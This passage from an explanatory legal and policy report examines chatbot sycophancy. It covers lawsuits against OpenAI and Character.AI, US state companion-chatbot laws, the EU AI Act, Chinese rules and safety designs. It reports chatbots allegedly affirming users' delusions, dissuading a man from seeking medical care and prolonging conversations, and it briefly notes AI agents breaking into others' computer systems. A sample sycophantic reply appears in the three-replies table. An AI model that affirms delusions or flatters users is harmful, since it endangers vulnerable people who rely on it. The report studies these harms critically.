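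OpenAI first responded by moving the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida had cited a federal law on children's privacy to support one of its state claims, but said it was making no federal claim. In September the federal court sent the case back because it lacked jurisdiction, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT deceives people.

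On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state wants OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop misrepresenting its safety. The motion also targets ChatGPT's use of first-person language and its attempts to prolong conversations. No ruling on the motion had appeared by early December 2026.

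The state argued in the motion that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed such limits and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". But support for slowing AI development is not an admission that ChatGPT misleads its customers. Much of the evidence that Stan describes concerns AI agents that broke into other organisations' computer systems, which is unrelated to sycophancy. The request about prolonged conversations is more relevant, but a chatbot could stop asking follow-up questions and still agree with everything a user said.

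Florida prosecutors have also opened a criminal investigation after reviewing the university gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

### Other states and the FTC

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders in January 2026 under the state's consumer protection and data privacy laws, several months before Florida sued OpenAI. Kentucky alleges that the company presented Character.AI as harmless entertainment while its characters exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm.

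Kentucky has a better argument than Florida about a chatbot's claims to care, because Character.AI sells the experience of talking to a character and attracted many young users. If the state can show that the company aimed the app at children, the court could consider how a child would understand "I love you". Character Technologies can respond that it warns users in the app to treat what characters say as fiction. Kentucky's lawyers would then need evidence that children ignore these warnings after weeks of intimate conversation.

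The suits that Texas, California and the group of eight states brought in the autumn of 2026 have added to the pressure on OpenAI. The number of suits does not independently confirm the allegations, especially since the eight states' complaints overlap heavily. As of early December, no reported decision in these cases had found a chatbot's sycophancy deceptive or unfair.

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character Technologies, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test for such outputs before releasing a model, allow independent audits, notify users exposed to harmful replies, and keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. The letter's main legal value may be as evidence of notice, which matters under a penalty provision like Florida's. A company that received it would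 struggle to claim that it could not have known regulators considered sycophancy a danger to consumers. The letter did not create new legal duties or establish that any company had broken the law.

The FTC began with a study in September 2025, ordering Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how the companies made money from engagement, approved characters and tested for harm to children. The agency can issue such orders without suspecting a company of wrongdoing. The responses could still be valuable evidence, because the companies know how engagement changes when their models become more or less agreeable.

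By October 2026 the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. It confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can issue subpoenas without having found a violation, and the reported requests do not mention sycophancy. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of its broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices, so the states may pose a greater financial threat to the companies.

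### Private claims and practising without a licence

California's Unfair Competition Law, which both Soelberg estates invoke, covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A plaintiff can base an "unlawful" claim on a breach of almost any other law, including one that individuals cannot normally enforce. But since 2004 a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the state's supreme court held that customers meet this condition if a false claim led them to buy a product they would not otherwise have bought. Brooks could therefore point to his subscription fee. Someone who became just as ill while using the free version might have no claim under this law.

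Several plaintiffs use the law to argue that ChatGPT practises a profession without a licence. According to McGuireWoods, Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT effectively practises psychotherapy because OpenAI designed it to use clinical empathy and open-ended prompts to change users' feelings and behaviour. California defines psychotherapy as the use of psychological methods in a "professional relationship", and OpenAI can argue that a general chatbot has no such relationship with its users. The parents' description would also fit the DOCTOR script of Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which suggests that the description is too broad. The parents can reply that Weizenbaum did not offer ELIZA to millions of people.

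The comparison with medicine is more straightforward, because California bars unlicensed people from diagnosing or treating a physical or mental condition. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose, argued in May 2026 that ChatGPT had violated this ban. They also want the court to pause ChatGPT Health, where people can upload their medical records (Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT’s ‘Unlicensed Practice of Medicine’ Led to Teen’s Death*). In late October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued, alleging that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A personal medication schedule looks much more like medical practice than general information about a drug does. However, both cases are about instructions, and neither depends on ChatGPT agreeing with a false belief.

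Scott Winters, a Florida pastor who nearly died of an embolism, is suing OpenAI. ChatGPT allegedly told him at first to see a physician, but later dropped that advice, played down his symptoms and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who urged him to get care, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. His claims include one under the Unfair Competition Law, FindLaw reports. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. This response helps OpenAI if the claim is that ChatGPT pretended to have a licence, but it is a poor answer to a claim that ChatGPT did a doctor's work without one.

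In an October 2026 suit, a man alleges that ChatGPT violated California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health struggles, and that this led to a crisis (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). If a court accepted his theory, it might also cover some harmful affirmations, such as telling a user "You are not delusional," which is arguably an assessment of his mental condition. Telling him that his mother is spying on him may do more harm, but the theory would not cover it because it doesn't assess his condition. After *Chiles*, OpenAI would also have a stronger free speech objection to any rule that treats conversation as therapy.

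Two other people who sued OpenAI that month, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law say Hill wanted to communicate with a dead loved one and Works wanted an authoritative and reliable source of information. Works's account fits the argument about undisclosed bias particularly well, because someone looking for reliable information would want to know that the source tends to agree with him. Hill's account would require a closer look at what ChatGPT told her it could do for her.

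Even a clear breach of a licensing law would not prove that the advice caused an injury. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court ruled that a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence was not evidence that he had treated a patient carelessly. New York's legislature later changed that rule, but the reasoning remains relevant because whether an adviser is licensed does not determine whether a particular piece of advice is good. Plaintiffs who paid for the unlawful service can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without proving that the advice injured them, but they may recover only the fee.

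## Statutes that set duties for chatbot operators

A state that sues under general consumer law has to persuade a court that sycophancy is deceptive or unfair. Legislators have begun to set more specific duties, requiring chatbot companies to disclose that the user is talking to a machine, detect a crisis and refer the user to help, refrain from manipulation, and restrict what children can use. By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

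### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to people in the state, so it covers a deployer even if another company trained the model. The bill defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. Bots used only for customer service or productivity are exempt, but people use ChatGPT for far more than that. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) think the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

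An operator must disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It may not let the chatbot talk to anyone unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and it must refer users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. From July 2027, it must report each year how many referrals it made. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexual content and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

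Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This right is not limited to users, so a relative or a stranger could try to sue. But the law does not require a chatbot to question a delusion.

Another California bill from 2025, Assembly Bill 1064, came closer to restricting chatbots that affirm users' beliefs. It would have barred children's access to companion chatbots that could foreseeably do certain harmful things, such as putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. The California Legislature's analysis, *AB 1064*, identifies sycophancy as a key concern. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he did not want to "effectively ban" the technology for children, and promised to work on a new one.

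On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators that admit children to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". They must also try to keep the chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, the chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation into the next, though the rule is looser for children aged 16 and over. A child can use the chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings.

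Operators must keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm for at least three years after certain events, including a child's death. These records would help a family's lawyers in discovery. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but emotional harm counts only if it is serious emotional distress.

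Adam's Law removes SB 243's rules for users known to be minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement rules don't start until 1 July. During those six months, the two statutes will give children in California little more protection than they give adults.

### New York

New York's first companion law, in force since 5 November 2025, defines an AI companion more narrowly than California's does. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, it is a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Replika qualifies. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT does not, though the state could point to its memory and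 the intimate conversations people have with it.

The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and every three hours after that. Unlike California's general disclosure rule, this requirement applies even if nobody could mistake the chatbot for a person. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day (New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025)). Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* confirms that injured people have no right to sue under it.

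Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers any generative AI that converses with users and adapts to what they write, unless the system serves only a narrow purpose such as customer service. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, including producing replies that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" and using personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before.

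The law is meant for minors, but it also protects some adults. An operator may offer the prohibited features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor, and the user's own word is not enough. An ill 56-year-old New Yorker whose age OpenAI had never checked would therefore be entitled to a ChatGPT that did not flatter him, but he would lose this protection if he passed an age check.

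The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. Penalties could also include shutting a chatbot down, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The statute does not expressly let users sue, but it voids contract terms that waive liability for violations.

### Washington, Oregon and other states

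The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses much the same three-part definition as New York's first law. It requires operators to try to stop their chatbots from giving minors "rewards or affirmations" for the purpose of reinforcing behaviour or prolonging use. A plaintiff would have to prove that purpose. OpenAI could answer that the affirmation was an unintended result of training, as it did about GPT-4o's April 2025 update.

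Oregon's rules on suicide apply to adults too and are more demanding than California's. Operators must use evidence-based methods to detect suicidal thoughts. If a user keeps expressing them after a referral, the operator must provide further intervention based on clinical best practice. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Under a rule like Oregon's, the company would have to show what else it did. Injured users can sue under the Oregon law for at least $1,000 per violation, but Miller Nash points out that the state attorney general cannot enforce it.

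Washington's law takes effect on the same day and restricts manipulative engagement techniques with minors. The version the House first passed, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), lists "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" as one example. The law treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice. Plaintiffs can recover their actual losses, and a court may triple that amount, according to Morgan Lewis (2026).

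Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have broader definitions that cover bots simulating human conversation, whether or not they sustain a relationship. Tobey and colleagues also found that several of the twelve laws extend the crisis protocol beyond suicide to severe emotional crises or violence towards others. Such a protocol could have covered Soelberg if he had told ChatGPT that he meant to hurt his mother, but it is much less certain that it would have covered his suspicion of her.

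### Congress and the threat to state laws

Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the best-known proposal, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. It would also make it a crime to offer chatbots that encourage suicide, or to offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct. In June 2026 Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, partly over fears of emotional dependence, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

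A Senate committee then advanced four online safety proposals, some of which address chatbots. The House had already passed a rival package that several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In November, senators still hoped to pass online safety measures through the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

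Unlike the similarly named SAFE KIDS Act, the draft SAFE AI Act concerns the most advanced AI models. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, Transformer reported in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Suzanne Adams was a third party, but her son, rather than a model, acted against her, so her estate would have to persuade a court that encouraging him counted as an action of the model. The clause is much better suited to cases such as an AI agent breaking into a stranger's computer.

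In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state statutes, so he also asked for a proposal for Congress to override them, with an exception for child safety. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would combine a federal duty of care with an override of state AI laws. The draft SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would leave stronger state laws in place. If Congress overrode state laws except those protecting children, the crisis protocols for adults would be at greatest risk.

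### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act does more for adults. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned several uses of AI. Violations can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation has five elements:

1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
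3. The objective or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
4. The person takes a decision that he would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to him, another person or a group.

The ban covers harm to another person, so it would protect someone like Suzanne Adams. The fourth element raises the question of whether the user would have acted anyway.

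A company would probably contest the second element, since "purposefully" suggests that the chatbot's agreement with the user must serve a purpose. But the European Commission recognised in its February 2025 guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for example because training on human feedback rewarded them. Researchers attribute sycophancy to much the same cause. The Commission is more lenient when the influence is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions, so a company with good sycophancy tests could cite them in its defence.

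Article 5 also bans AI systems from exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, but the system need not use a manipulative technique. The act takes its definition of disability from EU accessibility law, which includes long-term mental impairments, so it would cover chronic schizophrenia but might not cover a first psychotic episode that began three weeks ago.

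A regulator must also prove exploitation. A model that agrees with everyone does not obviously exploit users who are ill. The case would be stronger if the company knew that its model agreed more readily with users who seemed delusional and left it that way to keep them talking.

Article 50 requires less. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people learn, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, as it usually is with ChatGPT. Neither article gives an injured person a claim for compensation, which would have to rest on national tort law or the EU's Product Liability Directive.

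### China and the United Kingdom

China has the most direct rule on agreeable chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the rule, the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services, on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. Services may not pander excessively to users or foster emotional dependence in ways that damage their real relationships. They also may not manipulate users' emotions to lead them into unreasonable decisions. These prohibitions protect adults as well as children. In addition, operators may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

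The Chinese measures cover services that simulate a human personality and engage users in sustained emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants and question-answering tools that do not involve such interaction. People can use a general chatbot as both a work assistant and a confidant, so its operator could dispute whether the measures apply.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 targets services where users can encounter content from other users, along with search engines and pornography sites. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in 2024 that the act covers a chatbot if users can share their creations with one another or if it searches several websites. A chatbot that only talks to one user can fall outside the act. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by applying the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would apply to encouraging suicide, which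 is a crime in the UK, but not to affirming a delusion such as a user's belief that his printer is watching him, because that isn't a crime.

### A delusional adult using a general chatbot

Suppose that in December 2026 a 40-year-old man in Sacramento tells ChatGPT that his mother has bugged the printer, and ChatGPT agrees. He has not mentioned suicide.

| Duty | Usual trigger in US state laws | Effect in his case |
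|---|---|---|
| Disclose | The start of a chat, or a risk of mistaking the chatbot for a person | None in California, because he knows it is a program |
| Detect and refer | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | None until he mentions them |
| Refrain from manipulation | A user under 18 | None |
| Restrict access by age | A user under 18 | None |

If ChatGPT had told a user that his mother was spying on him, and he replied that he wanted to die, SB 243 would require a referral to a crisis service. The law would not stop ChatGPT from repeating the claim about his mother in its next reply. If he wrote instead that he wanted to kill her, SB 243 would not require a referral, because its protocol covers only suicide and self-harm.

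He would be slightly better off in Albany from January 2027 if OpenAI had not checked his age. In Munich, a regulator could invoke Article 5 of the EU AI Act, but would have to prove likely harm as well as manipulation or exploitation. In Beijing, he could complain of excessive pandering if the service was designed for emotional interaction.

Legislators have focused on suicide and minors partly because both are comparatively easy to write into a rule. An operator can recognise a message about wanting to die, and a user's age is a matter of fact. To identify a delusion, an operator has to judge whether the user's belief is false and whether the user is ill. A woman whose husband really is tracking her phone may write much the same messages as someone with a delusion about being tracked.

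### Breach and compliance in a negligence case

A statute can affect a lawsuit even if it gives the plaintiff no right to sue. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court can use a statute to define what reasonable care required. California presumes that a defendant was careless if the plaintiff shows four things:

1. The defendant violated a statute.
2. The violation caused the injury.
3. The injury was of the kind the statute was meant to prevent.
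4. The injured person belonged to the group it was meant to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done. States differ on the effect of breaching a statute. In Washington, for instance, a breach is usually only evidence of negligence, which jurors weigh with the other evidence.

The English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874) shows why a statute's purpose matters. A shipowner ignored an order to keep animals in pens, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved the sheep, but the plaintiff could not rely on the order because it was meant to prevent disease.

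If a user typed that he wanted to die and then killed himself, and the operator had no crisis protocol, every element except causation would be easy to prove. Suzanne Adams's estate would have the same problem as the owner of the sheep, because a rule about suicide is not meant to prevent murder, even if a referral might have led her son to treatment and saved her. Her estate couldn't use SB 243 in any case, since the law took effect after her death.

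Disclosure rules are even less useful to plaintiffs. An operator that fails to give the three-hour notice has broken New York's law, but the omission caused no harm if the user already knew he was talking to a program. A breach of the second New York law could be much more useful. If an operator's own tests showed that its model flattered users whose age the operator had not checked, a plaintiff could try to use that law's ban on sycophancy as the standard of care. The operator would reply that the legislature wrote the ban to protect minors, which might well succeed against an adult plaintiff.

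Compliance helps a company but is not normally a complete defence. Courts usually treat a statute as a minimum, so jurors may decide that a reasonable company would have done more. SB 243 and Adam's Law both provide that their duties add to those under other laws. OpenAI could therefore show jurors in a California case that it fully followed its suicide protocol, and the plaintiff could still argue that the protocol has no bearing on how ChatGPT handled a delusion. Congress could change this by passing a law that overrides state tort claims against companies that meet a federal standard.

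### Vague terms, free speech and age checks

New York's ban on sycophancy does not define the term. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A chatbot that tells a 15-year-old her essay is good may be flattering her or may be right. The Reason Foundation similarly argued in *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) that complying with Washington's bill would be "a guessing game".

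Courts regularly apply vague words such as "reasonable", and New York's attorney general can issue regulations that make the state's ban on sycophancy more precise. A regulator could use the counterfactual test from *Designed to Agree* and define sycophancy as changing a conclusion to match what the user hopes to hear. California's rule against flattery "disproportionate to the context" is clearer, because an operator can defend a chatbot's praise for an essay by showing that the essay is good. But the rule may not cover harmful affirmations that don't flatter the user. A chatbot could confirm a frightened child's delusion by saying "Your mother is spying on you" and still comply with California's wording, because the statement is neither praise nor flattery. New York's ban covers this case better if courts give "sycophancy" the meaning that AI researchers do.

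The free speech objection is weaker against disclosure duties than against restrictions on what a chatbot may say. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information in their advertising, and a notice that a chatbot is an AI is plainly factual. New York's ban on outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions" is much more vulnerable because it restricts replies according to their content. The state can argue that it is regulating a product feature for children. In *Brown*, however, the Court struck down a law restricting the sale of violent video games to minors, so protecting children is not enough by itself to save a restriction on speech.

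Supporters of age checks can cite a newer precedent, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify users' ages. The Court's reasoning depended on minors having no right to that material. Minors can lawfully read most of what a chatbot writes, so chatbot companies can argue that the decision does not extend to them.

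Age checks also require adults to give up some privacy. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that legislators are copying ineffective age checks and blanket bans from social media. Ambrose instead recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and warns that differing state rules would complicate compliance without protecting children well.

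New York addresses the privacy objection by requiring operators to delete the data after the check, with limited legal exceptions, and to offer at least one method that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. In California, app users will mostly not have to prove their age to the chatbot company, because their phones will send it an age bracket. Eichen and Leong expect web users to face facial analysis, identity documents or cryptographic checks. An operator can avoid age checks by giving every user the children's protections, but these include a two-hour daily limit that few companies will want to impose on paying adults.

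These methods intrude less on privacy, but they can only establish a user's age. A document or face scan can't identify an adult who is losing touch with reality. A law that protected such adults would require operators to look for signs of illness in users' conversations, which adults have more reason to object to than an age check.

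## Protecting vulnerable users by design

Users can be vulnerable because they are young, ill, in crisis or isolated, and some become vulnerable through using the chatbot.

### Traits, states and effects of the product

Some vulnerabilities are lasting traits, such as being 13 or having schizophrenia, so a company can respond to them through account settings. A parent can choose the settings for a child, and an adult with bipolar disorder can choose his own while he is well.

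Vulnerability can be temporary, as in mania, a suicidal crisis or weeks of isolation. An adult who is well in March may be manic in April, so safeguards have to respond to what users write.

Finally, the product itself can make users vulnerable. After months of long conversations, a user who started out curious may depend on the chatbot or hold a belief that it helped form. A company can't identify these people when they sign up, so it has to make the chatbot safer for everyone.

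A company that protected only users with a known diagnosis would miss many people at risk. Nicholls and colleagues point out that people with no psychiatric history have also developed delusions linked to chatbots.

### Three replies to one message

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot at three in the morning that the printer blinks whenever he speaks. He thinks his mother is using it to record him, and asks whether he is right.

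| Reply | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | "Trust your instincts. The blinking fits the pattern you've noticed, and she may well have something to hide." |
| Dismissive | "Printers don't spy on people. You are describing psychosis and I can't discuss this. See a doctor." |
| Careful | "That sounds frightening. A blinking light usually means a stuck job or a lost connection, and nothing you've told me shows that your mother is recording you. Have you been sleeping? Before you confront her, could you talk to a doctor or someone you trust?" |

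The dismissive reply is closer to the truth than the sycophantic one, but it diagnoses a stranger from one message and gives him a reason to stop listening. The careful reply takes his fear seriously without accepting his explanation for it. It would also do little harm if he were just tired and puzzled by his printer.

According to *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), psychiatrists in acute care question a delusion only cautiously, because a patient who feels attacked may become defensive and stop cooperating. Clinicians call this approach non-collusive empathy.

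OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply tells him that this cannot happen, offers exercises to calm him and suggests contacting a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. OpenAI can be this definite because the belief is impossible, unlike a belief that a printer contains a microphone, which could conceivably be true. The ending is weaker because it invites a man in crisis to keep talking to ChatGPT.

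### Training a model to reply with care

In September 2025, *The Psychogenic Machine* reported that eight leading models offered help or a referral in only about a third of the simulated turns that called for it. The following month, OpenAI announced that it had retrained GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 clinicians. In OpenAI's automated tests on over 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the new version behaved as the company wanted in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the August version.

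Clinicians found only 39% fewer undesirable replies on this topic from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another about which replies were desirable just 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 92% partly depends on whose judgement OpenAI used in the test.

Aquilina and colleagues independently tested six models in 4,200 conversations with simulated users. They paired each conversation with a delusional user with one in which the user was equally distressed but not delusional. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, while the four open-weight models did so in 41% to 61%.

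The weaker models recognised distress about equally well with or without a delusion, but some failed to act on it when the user was deluded. When users were thinking of harming themselves or others, for example, OLMo-3-7B directed them to sources of help in 37% of turns without a delusion and only 8% with one. Models also intervened less after accepting the user's premises for many turns in a row. However, the conversations lasted only 16 turns and included no delusions of persecution, so they are a poor guide to a case like Soelberg's.

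The real conversations in DelusionEval were harder. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 encouraged or assisted harm in fewer than 1% of the relevant replies, but actively discouraged it in only 63%. OpenAI and Google helped fund the research.

Anthropic reported a similar difficulty in December 2025. It had its models continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had not selected the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. It attributed the differences between models to a trade-off between warmth and pushback, and acknowledged that Haiku's pushback could feel excessive.

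Outside tests support that description of Haiku. Aquilina and colleagues rated it as more dismissive than GPT-5.5, though their raters often disagreed about dismissiveness. In a 30-day test by Sterna and colleagues, Haiku advised the user to step away from the chatbot on 28 days, starting on day 3, which they considered premature. GPT-5.1 Instant had the opposite fault. It consistently treated the conversation as a mental health problem from day 21 but never suggested a break from it.

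Claude Opus 4.5 was about as supportive as GPT-5.1 Instant and still advised the user to step away on 23 days, so a model can be supportive without keeping a sick person in the conversation. Nicholls and colleagues found that the safer models in their test could use an established relationship to help the user. These models acknowledged their earlier mistakes so that the user would not experience the change of position as a betrayal.

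Training can also reduce everyday sycophancy. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for relationship advice.

### Detecting a crisis and bringing in other people

A classifier is a model that scans conversations for signs such as suicidal thoughts. A classifier that reads each message separately can miss a user's gradual decline. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025).

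OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update meant to help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge over time, which the company announced in May. NeuronFeed reported that in OpenAI's internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The update initially covered only those dangers, so a man who feared his mother but threatened nobody might not have triggered it.

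Researchers have tried similar methods for delusions. In simulations for *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusional language escalated much less when the model adjusted its replies to a running score of how delusional the user sounded. Aquilina and colleagues found that telling a model to assess the user's distress did not stop it from confirming delusions. Telling it to look for a delusion and then plan its reply helped, but the models detected delusions unreliably. Llama-3.1-8B flagged delusions in 62% of messages that had none, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the real ones.

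Detection also helps users only if the company acts on it. Adler (2025) found in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Allan Brooks. This shows OpenAI had tools that could catch the problem, but not that it was running them on Brooks's account at the time.

OpenAI can route conversations it detects as sensitive from the model the user chose to a safer one. Its account of the October update doesn't include a separate test of routing, but the large differences between models suggest that it could help. Users attached to the first model may resent the switch.

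Anthropic's classifier displays a banner with local helplines when a conversation turns to suicide or self-harm. Under Anthropic's protocol, Claude should stay supportive while encouraging the user to contact other people. Common Sense Media (2026), a child safety group, found that Claude offered crisis resources to testers posing as teenagers and stayed on the subject when they tried to change it. The test shows the referral works as designed, but it did not measure whether people in crisis call the helplines.

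**Trusted contact.** Since May 2026, adults have been able to nominate someone for ChatGPT to alert, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If an automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact.
3. Trained reviewers assess the conversation, with a target of less than an hour.
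4. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message with no quotations from the chat.

ChatGPT's crisis feature, which alerts a contact the user has named, suits a person with recurrent illness who can set it up while well. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone already in crisis may struggle with the setup. The feature covers only self-harm. Extending it to delusions would be risky, because the contact may be the person the user fears. If Soelberg had named his mother, an alert might have warned her, but it might also have convinced him that she was monitoring him.

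Human reviewers can recognise when a classifier has mistaken a novel or a joke for a crisis, but they are slow. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

### Age prediction and parental controls

OpenAI estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age and the times of day it is active. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), users whose age is uncertain get the teenage version, and adults can leave it by verifying their age, for example with a selfie.

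The system misclassifies both minors and adults. It classified about 12% of minors as adults, The Decoder reported in March 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal. With roughly 100 million under-age users a week, that could leave 12 million children without the extra protection. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck in the teenage version and resented having to prove their age. OpenAI can move even a long-standing adult account to the teenage version if the prediction changes, according to its *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

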